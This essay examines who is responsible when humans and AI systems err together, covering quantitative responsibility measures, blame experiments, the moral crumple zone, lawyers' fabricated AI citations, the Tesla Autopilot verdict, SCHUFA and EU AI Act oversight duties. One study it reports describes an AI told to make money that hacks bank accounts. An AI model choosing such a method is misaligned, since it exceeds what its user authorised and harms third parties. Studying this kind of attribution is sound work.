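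A cheese factory in Israel shows how an average can mislead. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert that tells the operator a milk tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor in one of the 30 tanks reports a full tank as empty, and the flush ruins the milk, but 99.975% of alerts are true. Operators thought they could tell whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time, by remembering when they had filled it. But even when an operator believes a tank still has milk in it, there is a 99.8% chance that the alert is right. Walking over to check costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was true. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels, but this is so unlikely that the expected cost is only about 11 shekels. An operator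 who wants to save the factory money should therefore always obey the alert, which makes the operator's share in the decision 0.

The researchers then described a case to five employees in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought obeying the alert was mostly the correct action. The other four, including the chief financial officer, held the operator in the case fully or almost fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but think they show a tendency to blame people who were right to trust a machine.

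The managers had a better case than the score of 0 suggests. In the story, they complained that the operator had not consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier and was busy elsewhere. The figure of 99.975% describes the average alert, but a full tank normally lasts about four hours, so an alert after half an hour is much more suspicious. Whether the operator was careless depends on whether he had any reason to consult the supervisor, and an average can't show that.

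Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that their original measure cannot be calculated for a single event, because one event does not show how often things would have gone differently. They propose two other measures for such cases: the human's share in the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the action was given that information.

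Their numerical example could describe a bank employee who reviews payments of a risky kind, a fifth of which are fraudulent. The system flags one of them. Based on the flag alone, the probability of fraud is 72%. The employee has her own strong evidence against fraud, and based on that alone, the probability is 1%. Combining both correctly gives 8%. The first measure compares this 8% with the other two figures, using a standard distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The combined estimate is 0.58 away from the system's and 0.16 away from hers. Her share is 0.58 divided by the sum of the two distances, which is 79% using unrounded figures.

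She lets the payment through, and it turns out to be fraudulent. Suppose a correct decision earns 10 points, blocking an honest payment loses 10 and missing a fraud loses 20. With an 8% probability of fraud, letting the payment through earns 7.6 points on average, while blocking it loses 8.4. Her decision was therefore fully reasonable and scores 1 on the second measure, even though she supplied most of the information and overruled a machine that was right.

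The first measure describes what a rational person would have concluded from the evidence, since nobody can observe what the employee thought. The second measure's technical weakness is that the best available action always scores 1, but the score of a worse one depends on the units used for gains and losses. Blocking the payment scores practically 0 here, but it would score 0.85 if the same gains and losses were counted in hundreds of points.

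### One act among several

A different approach starts from the single event and asks how close a person's act came to making the difference. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. An act that did not contribute to the outcome at all scores 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote mattered, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5 in the first place, each of the six would score 1.

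Suppose a doctor and a program can each approve a drug that harms a patient. If the hospital requires both approvals, either could have prevented the harm by refusing, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If one approval is enough and both approve, the doctor's refusal would have prevented the harm only if the program had also refused. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and the doctor scores 1/2, as does the program. These degrees do not always add up to 100% either. They total 200% in the first case and 100% in the second. The first case fits Kiener's view that sharing responsibility does not reduce it, but the second does not.

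The two approaches give opposite results for the doctor who approves everything without reading it. Her average share under Douer and Meyer's model is 0, because her approvals are perfectly predictable and her presence makes no difference to how the hospital treats patients. But if her approval was required, her degree of responsibility for this patient's harm is 1, because she could have stopped it by refusing on this occasion. Both figures are correct, since the first is an average across patients and the second is for this patient alone.

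Chockler and Halpern's figure depends on how we describe the situation. If the hospital ran three copies of the program and any single approval was enough, the doctor's approval would matter only if all three copies withheld theirs, and her degree of responsibility would fall to 1/4. But if the copies always agree, it makes more sense to treat them as one program, which returns her degree to 1/2. Otherwise a hospital could reduce its doctors' responsibility by installing more copies of the same software.

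Douer and Meyer considered this formula and rejected it for their purpose. It applies to a known set of actions after the event, whereas an engineer designing a system needs to know what the human will contribute on average to future decisions. The formula has some support as a description of how people judge past events. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which it predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple test of whether each person's act had made the difference.

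A person's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

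The result therefore depends on whether the formula uses what the person knew or what they should have known. Suppose a doctor approves a drug that is fatal to patients with a certain condition, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that her patient has it. Her degree of blame for the death is 0.01. If she should have read the patient's chart, and reading it would have raised her estimate to 90%, her degree of blame is 0.9. The formula makes the knowledge condition precise, but people still have to argue about what she should have read.

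Even the degree of blame does not measure blameworthiness in the ordinary sense. A surgeon who performs a necessary operation with a 10% risk of death would have a degree of blame of 0.1 if the patient died, although she did nothing wrong. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives, which they think any moral judgment would need.

### Comparing the system with a human alone

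In hospitals and offices, the practical question is often whether introducing the AI caused the error. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, answer it with a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each part of a system affects the others. This lets them change one part and work out what would have happened. They consider systems in which the AI decides by itself when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human.

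They measure how blameworthy it is to adopt such a system by how much the system raises the probability of a wrong decision, compared with leaving every case to the human. This figure can be discounted if the system also saves money. They then call an individual error *avoidable* if the human alone would have decided correctly, and *inevitable* if the human alone would have made it too. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for avoidable errors and for inevitable errors that the AI did not flag. The human is responsible only for inevitable errors that the AI did flag.

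One of their case studies used 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. No doctors took part, so a stronger neural network stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI. On the F1 score, which combines how many cases a system finds with how many of its alarms are correct, the "doctor" alone scored 0.896 and the combined system 0.831. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable ones that the AI had not flagged, and 2 inevitable ones that it had. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

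The 73 avoidable errors are the most useful result, because they show what the hospital would lose by letting this AI work alone when it is confident. The rule for the 83 is more debatable. Flagging those X-rays would have changed nothing, since the "doctor" would have got them wrong too. Qi and colleagues admit that this seems counterintuitive but argue that an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. That is a reasonable standard for designing the system, but it doesn't establish what caused these errors.

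The rule for the human seems both too harsh and too lenient. It makes the doctor responsible for the flagged errors even if no doctor could have read those X-rays correctly. But if the AI flags a case and suggests the wrong answer, and a doctor who would have been right alone accepts it, the error is avoidable by definition. Responsibility then goes to the AI and the designer, and automation bias completely excuses the doctor, however carelessly she read the scan. The case study could not show this problem because it involved no doctor who might have given in to a suggestion.

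The sorting would also be harder with real doctors. Qi and colleagues used their stronger network as the "doctor", so they could run it on every X-ray to find out what it would have decided alone. A hospital would need its doctors to read at least a sample of scans without the AI, as the readers in the aneurysm study did.

### A small share and a lot of blame

A person's causal share in a decision can differ greatly from their blame for it, as with the fraudster who has a language model write to 10,000 pensioners. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use surprise, the idea behind entropy, to measure how much of a text comes from the person who requested it. They compare how surprising the text is, given the model's probabilities, with and without the person's instructions. If one of the letters carries 1,000 bits of surprise without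 the fraudster's instructions and 900 with them, his instructions account for 100 bits, or 10%. In their tests, people who had the model polish their own text scored high, and those who supplied only a title scored low. This is a sensible way to measure authorship, but a 10% share does not reduce the fraudster's blame.

People do not seem to separate causation from blame completely. When *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame.

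Treating a small share as an excuse would also reward neglect. A doctor who stops reading the files brings her measured share down to 0, the same as the operator who obeys a nearly perfect alert, but 0 was the right share for the operator, at least on average. Comparing the measured share with the calculated one would be more informative. If a careful doctor with this system would have a share of 19% and this doctor has 0, she is probably not checking. If the calculated share is 12% and hers is 46%, as it was for the students who overruled the light, she probably trusts herself too much. Either gap would give a hospital a reason to look into how she works.

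## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine err together?

Jurors, managers and newspaper readers assign blame without calculating each party's share. To study their judgments, psychologists have participants read a vignette, a few paragraphs describing an invented mistake, and rate how much blame each party deserves. The results seem to conflict. Participants blame the human less when an AI is involved in some experiments, and more in others.

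### A loan team that discriminates

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on bank lending with 1,801 participants. In the first, participants imagined processing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. Customers complained of discrimination, and an audit found the team responsible, but the story didn't indicate which of the two had made the mistake. Participants then rated themselves on a scale from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). Those paired with a colleague averaged 41, and those paired with an AI averaged 48.

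In the other three experiments, the gap was 9 to 14 points. The highest figure is probably 13, since the paper gives two values for one of the averages and only the lower one fits the rest of the analysis. The gap appeared whether participants imagined themselves in the team or judged someone else, and whether the team had falsified customers' finances or only put wrong numbers on files.

In the first experiment, people held an AI partner less responsible than a human colleague, even though this meant taking more of the responsibility themselves. They assigned slightly more than half of it to the AI, compared with 59% to the colleague. Their answers also varied more when the partner was an AI. The standard deviation was 33 points on a 100-point scale, which means that many people chose a position near one end or the other.

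Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived autonomy. Participants in the second experiment thought the human was freer to act than the AI, and this accounted for about 44% of the gap. In the fourth experiment, participants also rated the AI as having less of a mind than a colleague, for example as less able to tell right from wrong. These ratings did not predict how they assigned responsibility.

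The comparison somewhat favours autonomy, however. Participants rated both autonomy and responsibility on sliders between the two partners, but rated mind on a seven-point scale for the partner alone. Answers on two similar sliders tend to agree. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies, so they had not committed to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Finally, participants risked nothing by accepting responsibility in an imagined bank, while a real loan officer could lose her job.

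### Drivers, warning systems and automated cars

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching from the right. The driver's car had an AI assistant, either on or off, that could give advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately, from −100 to 100.

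When the cars crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible if the assistant had been on than if it had been off. Voice and vibration gave the same results. Most participants described the assistant as a tool but still held it partly responsible.

Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the same story about a warning system without AI. Switching it on did not raise its rating at all. The driver's rating fell by 17 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The evidence that people don't blame a plain instrument is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves the driver's responsibility unchanged.

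For cars that share the driving, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, varied who made the mistake. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver was on a safe course, but the backup driver steered into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup driver heavily (81 to 87 points out of 100) and about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In the other story, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the backup driver failed to intervene. The ratings, which combine blame and causal responsibility, were:

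| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Machines got 10 to 15 points less blame when they shared the car with a human. Humans got about the same blame whoever their partner was. Participants thought the two drivers were equally competent, so a belief that the machine drove worse doesn't explain the difference. The difference disappeared when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

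### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers asked about responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider on which every point not given to the AI goes to the human. Suppose the participants in the car study, who rated each driver separately, had instead divided 100 points in proportion to their ratings. A human backup driver would have received 50 points with a human partner and 56 with a machine, and a human main driver would have received 50 and 59. A machine partner would then seem to add six to nine points to the human's responsibility, even though the main driver's separate rating rose by only four points and the backup driver's fell by one.

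The studies also made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared an active assistant with one that was switched off, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. Both findings can be right, because an AI may reduce the blame on a person who would otherwise have acted alone and still take less blame than a human colleague would.

Whoever acted last does not always get more of the blame. When both erred in the car study, people blamed the human more than the machine, whichever position the human held. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes a user who tells an AI to make money, which the AI does by hacking bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. When the user had asked for the hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. The AI acted last in both versions,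 so participants seem to have cared more about who chose the harmful method than about who acted last.

The effect of calling an AI a teammate instead of a tool is harder to determine. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that teamwork makes people think about each partner's role, but they did not test the same AI under both descriptions. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), the partner only gave advice. When the decision-maker followed it, participants assigned a human adviser just two or three points more responsibility than an AI adviser. They did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human than for following an AI. This fits the idea that advisers and teammates are different, but it is weak evidence because the experiments differed in many other ways.

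### Jurors and radiologists

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the story did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

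The radiologist made the same mistake each time. It may deserve harsher judgment if the AI found the bleeding, because the radiologist then had a warning and a chance to look again. But how much a warning should count depends on how often such warnings are false. If 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding and an AI flags 45 of these along with 95 healthy ones, a radiologist who dismisses one of its 140 alarms will be right about two times in three. A jury, however, hears only about a time when she was wrong. In the experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

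Jurors also cared about how the radiologist had worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleeding. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that the difference may come from reading the scan twice or from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either is a sensible sign of care, though neither changed the outcome for the patient.

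Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, looked at treatment. A doctor gave a cancer patient either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, with or against an AI's advice, and the patient came to harm. The 1,202 American participants, surveyed in 2023, rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

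| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had advised it | The AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added 0.42 points for either dose. German doctors, whose colleagues advise courts there as experts, also thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's advice to give the standard dose than to reject it.

Doctors who agree with a machine for fear of blame therefore have some reason for that fear. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says that this fear leads to additional tests and anxiety for patients. A doctor who correctly overrules an AI will seldom face a jury.

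### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the technology's reputation rather than people.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves, without its usual protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The remedy was to push the nose down. But the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered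 the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators listed the plane's feedback to the crew, the crew's training and the pilots' responses among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover still goes wrong, it counts as the pilot's failure.

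Elish herself says the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. The news reports therefore had reason to blame them, but should not have left out most of the other causes.

People sometimes blame the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing them to the software. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly just after a highly publicised accident, when few people know the causes.

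The car experiments support half of Elish's claim. People blamed the machine less when it shared a mistake with a human, but they did not blame the human much more. They also gave about 30 points of blame to a passenger in a fully automated car, who had no control. This may not be evidence of a moral crumple zone, because people also gave the car or its manufacturer between 18 and 36 points when a human drove an ordinary car badly. They may assign some blame to anyone a researcher asks about.

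Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested more directly how people reassign the machine's share of the blame. In a preregistered experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a voice cloned from TikTok videos. They divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

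In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim, even though the company had put the AI into use. The range is wide because there are several ways to count these shifts. For example, if a juror divides the AI's 20 points among the others in proportion to their existing fault, the victim's percentage rises although the juror's view of the victim may not have changed. Even the low figure matters, because the victim often has less control over the machine than any pilot does.

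### Popular judgment and the chess convention

Popular judgment seems to support the chess convention only in part. People tend to give the human more responsibility when the partner is a machine, but they still give the machine some, which the convention does not. They also apply neither of the convention's tests consistently. When a human main driver and a machine backup both failed, people blamed the human more, even though the machine had the last chance to prevent the death. In the hacking case, they blamed the AI that chose to hack, although the user, who only wanted money, had supplied the goal.

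Popular judgment and the convention both assume that the human is in charge. The loan stories left out who could overrule whom. Participants assumed that the human had more freedom, which partly explains why they held the human more responsible. In advanced chess the assumption is true, because the rules let the player reject any move the engine suggests. It may be false for a loan officer who has 30 seconds per file and a manager who questions every override, and participants' assumption is not evidence that she is free to overrule the AI.

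A defender of the convention could reply that responsibility depends partly on what people expect of one another. This supports holding people accountable more than it supports blaming them. Even if every juror believed that Simpson's operator could have spared the helicopter, the operator still could not have reacted fast enough to do so.

People seem to adjust their judgments when they know how much control someone had. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. This supports the control condition, but it supports the convention only where the human really has control.

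People also judge success differently from the advanced chess convention. When the driver in Longin and colleagues' story avoided the crash, participants gave the active AI assistant about as much responsibility as the driver, but when the cars collided, they held the driver much more responsible. In Maastricht, Stellwagen received the whole point for a win that included his computer's rook move, just as Lanchava took the whole loss after following her engine's advice. If spectators scored advanced chess the way these participants judged driving, players would share credit for wins with the engine but still take most of the blame for losses.

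## Whom does the law hold responsible when a machine advises?

Participants in these experiments judged imagined cases, but courts and legislatures must decide who is responsible in real ones, because somebody has to compensate the injured person, pay the fine or lose a licence. Their rules mostly concern liability rather than blame, and they differ on who is responsible. Sometimes it is the person who approved the machine's work, sometimes that person shares responsibility with the manufacturer, and sometimes a company bears all of it. In one European case, judges treated the machine's output as the decision itself.

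### The person who signs

The final-choice test works well in cases about lawyers who rely on chatbots. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court considered an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The lawyer had written drafts, used ChatGPT to improve them, and filed the result without checking the quotations against the cases. He said he had not known that ChatGPT makes things up. The court fined him $10,000 anyway and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source.

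Aristotle would not have accepted the lawyer's excuse of ignorance either, because the ignorance was his own fault. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and lawyers learn how to do it in their first year. Unlike Simpson's commander, he had both control and an easy way to know.

Legal responsibility for an error changes little when the source is a machine. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), an English solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done, partly with AI tools. Of the 45 cases he put before the court, 18 did not exist. The judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer depended on his client for legal research. They referred him to the solicitors' regulator, as they would have if the client had invented the cases without AI.

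Even here, people other than the signer have duties. The English judges told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps against the misuse of AI. In the California case, the court refused to award the opposing lawyers the fees they had requested as a sanction, because they had not noticed the invented quotations themselves.

A doctor who accepts a machine's diagnosis has the final choice too, so a court examines her conduct, but she is liable for negligence only if she fell below the professional standard of care. In England, the usual test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which held that a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors in her field accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), judges can reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis.

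By this standard, a radiologist who studies a scan and agrees with an AI that wrongly clears it is not negligent if responsible radiologists would have read it the same way, even though she made the final choice. A radiologist who barely looked at the scan would struggle to find a colleague to defend her, but the final-choice test treats both the same.

The legal standard of care also depends on what other doctors do. At present, a doctor who disregards an AI and gives the usual treatment can defend that choice as ordinary practice. If most hospitals start running an AI check on every scan, leaving it out may become negligent. Judges have occasionally required a precaution before the profession adopted it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held a woman's ophthalmologists negligent for not giving her a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession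 did not consider the test necessary for patients under 40. Most other American courts have not followed that decision and leave the standard largely to doctors.

### A third for the manufacturer

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Enhanced Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, the car went through a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

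Tesla's defence was close to the final-choice test. According to Exlitem, Tesla argued that Autopilot only assists the driver, that the company warns every owner to stay alert with hands on the wheel, and that McGee's negligence was a "superseding cause" of the crash. In law, a superseding cause is a later event that releases an earlier wrongdoer from liability. Tesla also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

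The other side focused on what Tesla could have done about inattentive drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death* reports testimony from Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator. She said competing systems from General Motors and Ford monitored the driver's eyes, whereas Tesla's required only an occasional touch of the steering wheel. That check can miss a driver who is looking for a phone on the floor, because the driver can still touch the wheel.

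On August 1, 2025, the jury found that Tesla had sold a defective product and that the defect was a legal cause of the crash. It held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The money worked out like this:

| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
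| Compensation for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla therefore had a third of the responsibility but owed about three-quarters of the total damages. The percentages divided only the compensation, and the jury imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. The 67% and 33% are therefore not a complete judgment of how badly each party behaved.

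The jurors also did not use a formula to calculate the percentages. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give McGee and Tesla each a degree of responsibility of 1 if either an attentive driver or a better monitoring system alone would have prevented the crash. The jury had to make its two figures add up to 100% because it was dividing responsibility for the damages.

The verdict may not stand. Tesla asked the trial court to throw it out, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in early 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports the jury verdict". Tesla then went to a federal appeals court, where the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia took its side in July. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report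 on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), the attorneys general want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would help Tesla only if the court counted Tesla's part of the compensation alone, which would make the limit about $128 million. Three times the full compensation would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

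### Protection for the person in the driving seat

The British Parliament chose a different arrangement for cars that drive themselves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who does not commit an offence through the way the car drives while it is driving itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company that obtained the authorisation or suspend the authorisation.

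The user-in-charge keeps some duties. She must be fit to drive, so she can't be drunk, and she remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. The car can issue a "transition demand", a signal that she must take over within a set period. Once that period ends, she is responsible for the driving again, even if she hasn't touched the wheel.

Under the final-choice test, she might be responsible all along, because she could have taken the wheel at any time. Parliament evidently did not think this power was enough to make her responsible. A person who is allowed to stop watching the road won't notice that the car is about to run a red light, so being able to take the wheel does little to help her prevent it. The transition period also answers Porter and colleagues' objection to instantaneous takeovers, though how well it does so depends largely on how long it lasts and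 how well the signal gets a distracted person's attention.

None of this would have helped McGee, because his car only assisted him and would not have qualified as self-driving, so he would have remained an ordinary driver. The Act does try to prevent mistakes like his by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer pays people the car injures, and they do not first have to find out whether the software was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer. The 2024 Act's protection for users will come later. In June 2025, the government said it would put that Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

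### When a score is already the decision

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company may already have made the decision when it calculates a credit score, even though the bank that receives the score has the final choice about whether to lend.

The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the result. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions and only supplied information to the companies that did.

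Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand that a human review the case. SCHUFA's argument would have put its scores outside this rule, since a score is not itself a refusal.

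The Court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to question a bank that did not know how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

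This ruling is the clearest rejection of the final-choice test in European law. Under that test, only the bank would be the decision-maker. The Court looked at whose judgment determined the result, which is closer to Douer and Meyer's approach. The bank still has its own duties because it chose to refuse the loan, so a single refusal can involve two decisions by two companies.

The judges did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Suppose one lender automatically rejects everyone below a threshold, while another reads each file carefully and rejects 97% of the same people. The first clearly draws strongly on the score. The second may simply agree with it, and a regulator can't tell the two lenders apart from the rejection rate alone. The distinction matters less to the applicants than to someone assigning blame, since either way the applicants need to know what was wrong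 with their score.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-203/22 that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. She has this right to accountability whether or not anyone made a mistake.

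### Duties to oversee

GDPR rights mostly help people after a machine has affected them. The EU's AI Act also sets rules in advance for the human's role in systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, migration and credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

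- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The fourth item is roughly the final choice, so the Act treats the power to refuse as only part of oversight. It also requires the provider to supply much of the knowledge a person needs to use that power well. This makes Article 14 considerably more demanding than many of the policies Green criticised.

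Providers can't decide who will oversee the system, so Article 26 gives that job to the deployer, the hospital, bank or other organisation that uses it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* says deployers must assign oversight to people with the "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 doesn't mention time explicitly, but if "support" includes enough time to do the work, a hospital that gives one doctor 200 AI-assisted diagnoses a day could break this rule however well it trains her.

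The duty about automation bias offers limited protection. A provider has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, but a person can know about it and still accept a wrong diagnosis, as trained doctors did in the experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can build a clear warning into its software, but the hospital decides whether doctors have to justify every override to a manager.

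For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them misses one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100. But if both start from the same high-confidence match on the same screen, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the pair may do little better than one person. Most of the benefit of a second person therefore depends on the two checks being separate. The law can exempt police, migration and border authorities from the requirement where it would be disproportionate, and a false match can harm a person far more there than at an office entrance.

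None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems have a further exemption. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2028 that is exempt from Article 14. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make their older systems comply.

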